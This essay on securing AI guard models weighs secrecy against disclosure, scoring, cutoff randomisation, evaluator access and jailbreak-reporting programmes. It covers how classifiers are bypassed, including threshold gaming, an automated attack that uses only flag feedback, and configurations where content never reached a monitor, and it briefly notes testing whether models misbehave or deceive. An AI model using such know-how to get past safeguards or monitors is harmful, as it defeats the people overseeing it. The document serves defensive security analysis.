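Anthropic considers the Amazon bypass minor because less capable models could produce the same results. The bypass reached only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless. A wide margin keeps some of its value when adversaries know about it, since a small bypass still doesn't reach the most dangerous requests, but it also means more refusals for legitimate users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a wider cybersecurity margin because that model is more capable, but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

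Despite the margin, the UK AI Security Institute got past Fable 5's launch safeguards on some single queries within a few hours, SC Media reports. The institute did not complete long harmful tasks, and it cautioned against using the time this took to measure relative robustness.

Developers also have to decide which reports need an immediate response. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes how, days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic disputed an outside hacker's claim to have jailbroken it. Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4 for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A public method gets the full score for ease of discovery, while one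 that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

A quick patch tends to block too much, and narrowing it takes longer. Anthropic took several weeks to narrow Fable 5's biology block, which included consulting experts and checking that the retrained classifier still caught harmful requests.

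A company that runs its own classifier can give every user the repaired version at once. With a downloadable guard model, each operator has to install the update. The old version remains available, and anyone can compare the two to look for what changed.

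## How much protection does secrecy give, and who should be told what?

Hiding a guard model's details can delay an adversary from finding its mistakes, but it doesn't remove them. The delay is useful if the operator finds and fixes the mistakes first. Secrecy can also delay people who would have found and reported them.

The share of time that a system has an open jailbreak is R / (D + R), where D is the time before a new jailbreak appears and R is the time to repair it. In the earlier example, D was 60 days and R was 18 days, so the share was about 23%. If secrecy doubles D to 120 days, the share falls to 13%. If secrecy also doubles R to 36 days, because fewer outsiders study the system and report what they find, the share returns to 23%. These numbers are invented, but much of the dispute over secrecy is about which delay it lengthens by the larger factor.

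### The case for secrecy as one layer

In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) uses ideas from game theory to defend secrecy. He distinguishes a player's secrets from the player's type. In poker, the secrets are the cards in a player's hand, and the type includes how that player tends to bet. A cipher's key is a secret, and its method is part of its type. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume the type is public, but Pavlovic argues that a defender can improve its odds by studying attackers' habits while obscuring its own.

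He illustrates this with a game in which an attacker and a defender have equal forces and territories with borders of equal length. The attacker wins by shrinking the defender's territory below a certain size. A defender who only pushes back against each attack eventually loses, because the attacker surrounds the territory, sees where the defence is thinnest and pushes there next. A defender who gives up a little ground can lure the attacker into view, then anticipate and prevent its next moves. This defender wins in the long run if it starts with enough territory.

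A company that runs a guard model can watch a suspicious account for a while before banning it, learn what its owner is trying, and retrain the guard model on those attempts. The adversary then has to find out again what works, and the guard model may flag each attempt. Keeping the new version's details private slows the adversary further.

Pavlovic's game gives more support for learning about attackers than for hiding from them. In the game, the defender wins by seeing the attacker's moves, and the attacker takes every bait. Pavlovic acknowledges that real attackers take bait less reliably, and he says the benefit of obscuring the defender still needs confirmation. He also warns that profiling opponents causes many false positives and advises defenders to set high thresholds, which for a guard model means letting more harmful messages through.

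His example of film DVDs shows how much protection obscurity can give. Every disc has to carry its own decryption key, or nobody could play it, so the copy protection relied on people not knowing where to find the key. That stopped most customers but not the sophisticated ones. When the obscurity stopped working, the industry added new features or went to court.

Stopping most people is very useful to an operator who wants to reduce casual misuse. It is less useful against mass-casualty weapons, where one sophisticated adversary may be enough. Also, like DVD-copying software, a jailbreak is hard to create and easy to share. Secrecy makes a jailbreak harder to find, but it doesn't hinder the people who receive it afterwards.

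### The case against relying on it

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that secrecy can help a developer who has built the best protections available, because attackers have to spend time working out how those protections function. Hall and colleagues object to making secrecy the main protection, because it encourages false confidence and keeps out people who would have found the weaknesses.

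Anonymised data is an example of false confidence. Organisations used to strip names from datasets and publish the rest, assuming nobody could tell whose records they were. Researchers then identified people in data from AOL, Netflix and population registers. Others had raised doubts years before, but organisations took the risk seriously only after these demonstrations, when it was too late to withdraw the data. The developer of a private guard model could make the same mistake by treating a lack of reported jailbreaks as evidence of security.

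Hall and colleagues point out that the vulnerability is the flaw, not the attack someone publishes. Anyone who finds a hidden flaw can still exploit it. Publishing flaws lets other developers avoid them, but openness helps only if people study the system and its developers repair it promptly. Openness alone hasn't made guard models robust. Anyone can inspect Llama Guard 3 8B, yet it missed all 100 harmful requests in Bassani and Sanchez's fitted test.

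Hall and colleagues also concede that publishing a measure makes it easier to game, and AI systems depend on measures at every stage, including their guardrails. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in computer security. Publishing exactly how a guard model scores messages may make the score a worse guide to harm, whereas publishing a lock's design doesn't make the lock worse at distinguishing the right key from the wrong one.

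Hall and colleagues lean towards disclosure, because anyone who analyses a system without knowing its measures will understand it poorly. But they also say that transparency doesn't require publishing every detail. Goodhart's law is a reason to withhold scores and cutoffs from people who might game them, but not from testers, so a developer can treat the two groups differently.

### Hiding the scores

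If an operator hides the scores, an adversary can't tell whether a change to a message has brought it closer to the cutoff. Kanwat's experiment suggests that this feedback helps an adversary more than knowing the policy's exact wording.

Exact scores can also reveal details of the model itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that people can infer parts of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities, which many guard models use to compute their scores.

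Hiding scores won't stop a persistent adversary. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack on leading classifiers that needed to know only whether each message was flagged (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*). They recommend that defenders also monitor across many messages.

An operator could try to hide the flag as well, such as by quietly passing blocked requests to a weaker model. This would be much harder on honest users. A nurse who asks about overdoses would get a worse answer and have no reason to look for a better one elsewhere.

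Hiding scores hurts business customers more than individual users. A company that buys moderation as a service needs scores to choose its own cutoff and to check calibration. If it sees only verdicts, it can count the errors but can't tell which were close to the cutoff.

A person who wants to contest a block needs to know the category and wording of the rule she supposedly broke. A toxicologist whose question is blocked can't work that out from a score of 0.93. The category and wording also help an adversary less than a score would. So hiding a private classifier's scores from the public seems worthwhile if users still learn the reason for a block. It achieves little for an open-weight guard model, because anyone who knows or guesses which model an operator uses can compute the scores.

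### Rotating the output schema

An operator could have the guard model answer with a new random four-letter code in place of "safe" for every message, so that text copied from an old verdict no longer matches. There are 26^4 such codes, so a guess would match about once in 457,000 messages. Carlini and colleagues would probably accept this as a legitimate secret, since the code changes with every message and users never see it.

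Rotating the format mainly prevents parsing failures, but reading the verdict from a fixed field already prevents nearly all of these without requiring secrecy. Rotation may also help if a familiar-looking verdict in the message would have swayed the guard model. It doesn't help against a false claim that a human has approved the message, because whether that claim works doesn't depend on the format.

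Rotation could also make the guard model less accurate. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy varied widely when Young swapped whole sets of instructions, though changing only the verdict words might harm it less. Measuring rotation's benefit would take a separate experiment that compares attacks on a fixed schema with attacks on a rotating one.

Changing the two verdict words also changes the score for the same message, because the score compares their logits. Each pair of words therefore needs its own cutoff. An operator can measure a cutoff for each of five pairs used in rotation, but not for a new pair drawn for every message.

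Rotating the output format does little direct harm to users, who never see the schema. It does more harm to testers, since a message that passed last week may fail today only because the format has changed. For a system that already reads its verdict from a fixed place, rotation doesn't seem worthwhile.

### Randomising the cutoff

Threshold gaming works best when the cutoff is fixed. Suppose an operator replaces a fixed cutoff of 0.5 with one that the software draws at random between 0.4 and 0.6 for each message. The table shows the chance that a message gets through.

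| Score | Fixed cutoff of 0.5 | Random cutoff, one try | Random cutoff, at least once in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 100% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 0.55 | 0% | 25% | 76% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the threshold is randomised, an adversary who has softened a message to 0.45 can no longer count on it getting through, but one whose message scores 0.55 now has a chance. With enough tries, randomisation helps the adversary at 0.55 more than it hinders the one at 0.45.

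The random cutoff adds few false positives. In the earlier invented example, 500 harmless messages in a million scored at least 0.5 and another 250 scored between 0.4 and 0.5. If 150 of the 500 scored below 0.6 and the scores were evenly spread, the random cutoff would block about 525 harmless messages instead of 500. Three harmful messages had been softened to score 0.45. The random cutoff would stop an average of 0.75 of them on the first try, but only about 0.2 if their senders tried twice. Lowering the fixed cutoff to 0.4 would stop all three but block 250 more harmless messages than a cutoff of 0.5.

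A random cutoff is more useful when the operator also monitors accounts, because each failed attempt can raise a flag. The operator could also draw one cutoff per account per day, so that resending a message wouldn't help until the next day, although someone with several accounts would still get several draws.

Results on related problems are not encouraging. Uncertainty about the cutoff had little effect in Hikri and Rosenfeld's model, and random resizing didn't protect the image classifier that Athalye and colleagues attacked. If a guard model's scores tend to jump, as Lek and colleagues observed in several models, few messages fall in the random band, so the random draw rarely changes the decision.

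Randomisation is also hard to justify to users. Two people can ask the same question and get different results, and someone who complains may not be able to reproduce the block. An operator that logs every random draw can reconstruct the decision, but a cutoff that happened to be strict is a weak reason to refuse a legitimate question.

The random cutoff makes more work for testers who see only the outcomes. If the cutoff is fixed and the guard model always gives the same score, one try shows whether a message passes, but with the random cutoff a tester would need about 290 tries to estimate a 75% pass rate to within 5 percentage points. Telling testers the score and the cutoff's range removes most of this extra work, because they can then calculate the rate without any tries.

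### How much should evaluators see?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers scores, reasoning and design details that they withheld from the public. Charnock and colleagues propose a common scale for such access. They divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have, and combine the first two into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
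|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send queries and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as activations or log-probabilities | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

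The scale is partly an attempt to interpret European rules. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, but the code doesn't define any of them. Charnock and colleagues match the three terms to AL1, AL2 and AL3 in that order, so a company could claim best practice while giving evaluators nothing beyond queries and outputs. They expect the standards to change over time, and their reading doesn't bind regulators.

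The levels describe tests for dangerous capabilities, so they fit guard models only loosely. Seeing a classifier's live scores would probably count as grey-box access. A tester at AL1 would see only what the protected chatbot returns, roughly as an outsider would, and would need far more attempts to find the same weakness than a tester who sees the scores.

Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with access to safety classifiers could learn the classifiers' weaknesses and how to bypass the classifiers, and that adversaries could use this knowledge if it leaked. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. The researchers propose protections familiar from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of which files people open, on-site reading rooms, and limiting each person's access to the information their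 job requires. A company can also let evaluators run tests through an interface without giving them the weights.

Charnock and colleagues think these measures can probably contain the risks, but they base this on practice elsewhere and don't measure how often evaluators leak. Kerckhoffs's principle offers a different reassurance. If one evaluator's leak would ruin a classifier, the classifier relies too heavily on secrecy, and its developer needs to know that anyway.

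The time evaluators have matters as much as their access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the UK institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. By contrast, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

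### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 both companies went further by bringing evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows evaluators the material and lets them publish their conclusions.

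Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but the company can make them remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, is an early example of how much that power can matter. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

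An evaluator reporting on a guard model could follow the same pattern, publishing how easily testers got past the classifier, what access they had and how long they took, while withholding the method. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, but they would know what was missing. They should also look at the reason for each redaction. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a commercial or strategic concern unrelated to people trying to get past a filter.

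OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar programme with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16, 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the quality of the company's internal tests.

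These first projects mostly concern whether OpenAI's models misbehave during training and internal use, not whether outsiders can get past its guard models. METR and OpenAI have tentatively agreed on the most relevant project, a further test of OpenAI's monitors.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms Apollo accepted. OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

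OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the programme falls well short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow assignments and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

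Slack access could help evaluators test a classifier. Some of the faults that the UK institute found at OpenAI were configurations in which content never reached a monitor, and engineers may discuss such gaps long before anyone documents them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues for employee-level access, on the grounds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo benefits from such arrangements, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Access alone isn't enough. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

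### When a company says no

A company that grants access voluntarily can also withhold it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, 2026, without first letting the UK institute test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that comparable American organisations did get access.

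Anthropic's reasons remain unconfirmed. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The UK government said publicly that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) discussed the decision in the context of growing worries about transparency in the industry.

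Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards and relies heavily on restricting who can use it, so the institute's absence probably mattered less for guard models than it would have for a public release. But the institute had helped find serious weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Excluding such a tester does little to keep details from adversaries and removes one of the few groups that could compare a new system with earlier ones.

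### Reporting faults from outside

Most people who find a jailbreak don't work at an AI company. Computer security handles reports from outsiders through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately, allows a limited time to fix the fault, and then publishes it. The delay protects users, and publication stops the developer from hiding the problem.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have broadly welcomed programmes that invite reports of ways past AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advise developers to define clearly what counts as success, to review the system and deal with the weaknesses they find before inviting outsiders, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce. The agencies warn that sorting reports takes a lot of work and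 that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. They leave open how public such programmes should be, and how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model will be used.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, think the existing programmes for reporting jailbreaks are too secretive. In August 2026, they reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting them. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even faults that the company had already fixed, unless the company consented to publication. Both companies graded reports by criteria that participants couldn't see.

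Security is a weak reason to hide grading criteria. The criteria describe how serious a successful jailbreak is, so publishing them would reveal little about how to produce one. Hiding them makes it difficult for a researcher to contest a low grade, and the company that assigns the grade has a reputation to protect.

Reporting routes at other companies were worse. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI either had no vulnerability programme or excluded jailbreaks from it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long, cross-disciplinary work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both have reported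 jailbreaks themselves, so they know the system's failings but see it mainly from the reporter's side.

Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure after the US government's intervention over Fable 5, not to any difference in risk between cyberattacks and other harms.

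They want agreements that keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their findings in general terms once a fix is in place. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports by a common standard, notify all affected companies at once and publish how long repairs take. It would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's process, though it depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

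A clearinghouse would be especially useful for guard models because they often share weaknesses. It would have to set embargoes carefully, though, because a disclosed weakness may affect other guard models too, and some operators of open-weight guard models install updates late or never. Publishing a general description after the fix would let those operators know they need to update, without giving adversaries the full prompt to use against those who haven't.
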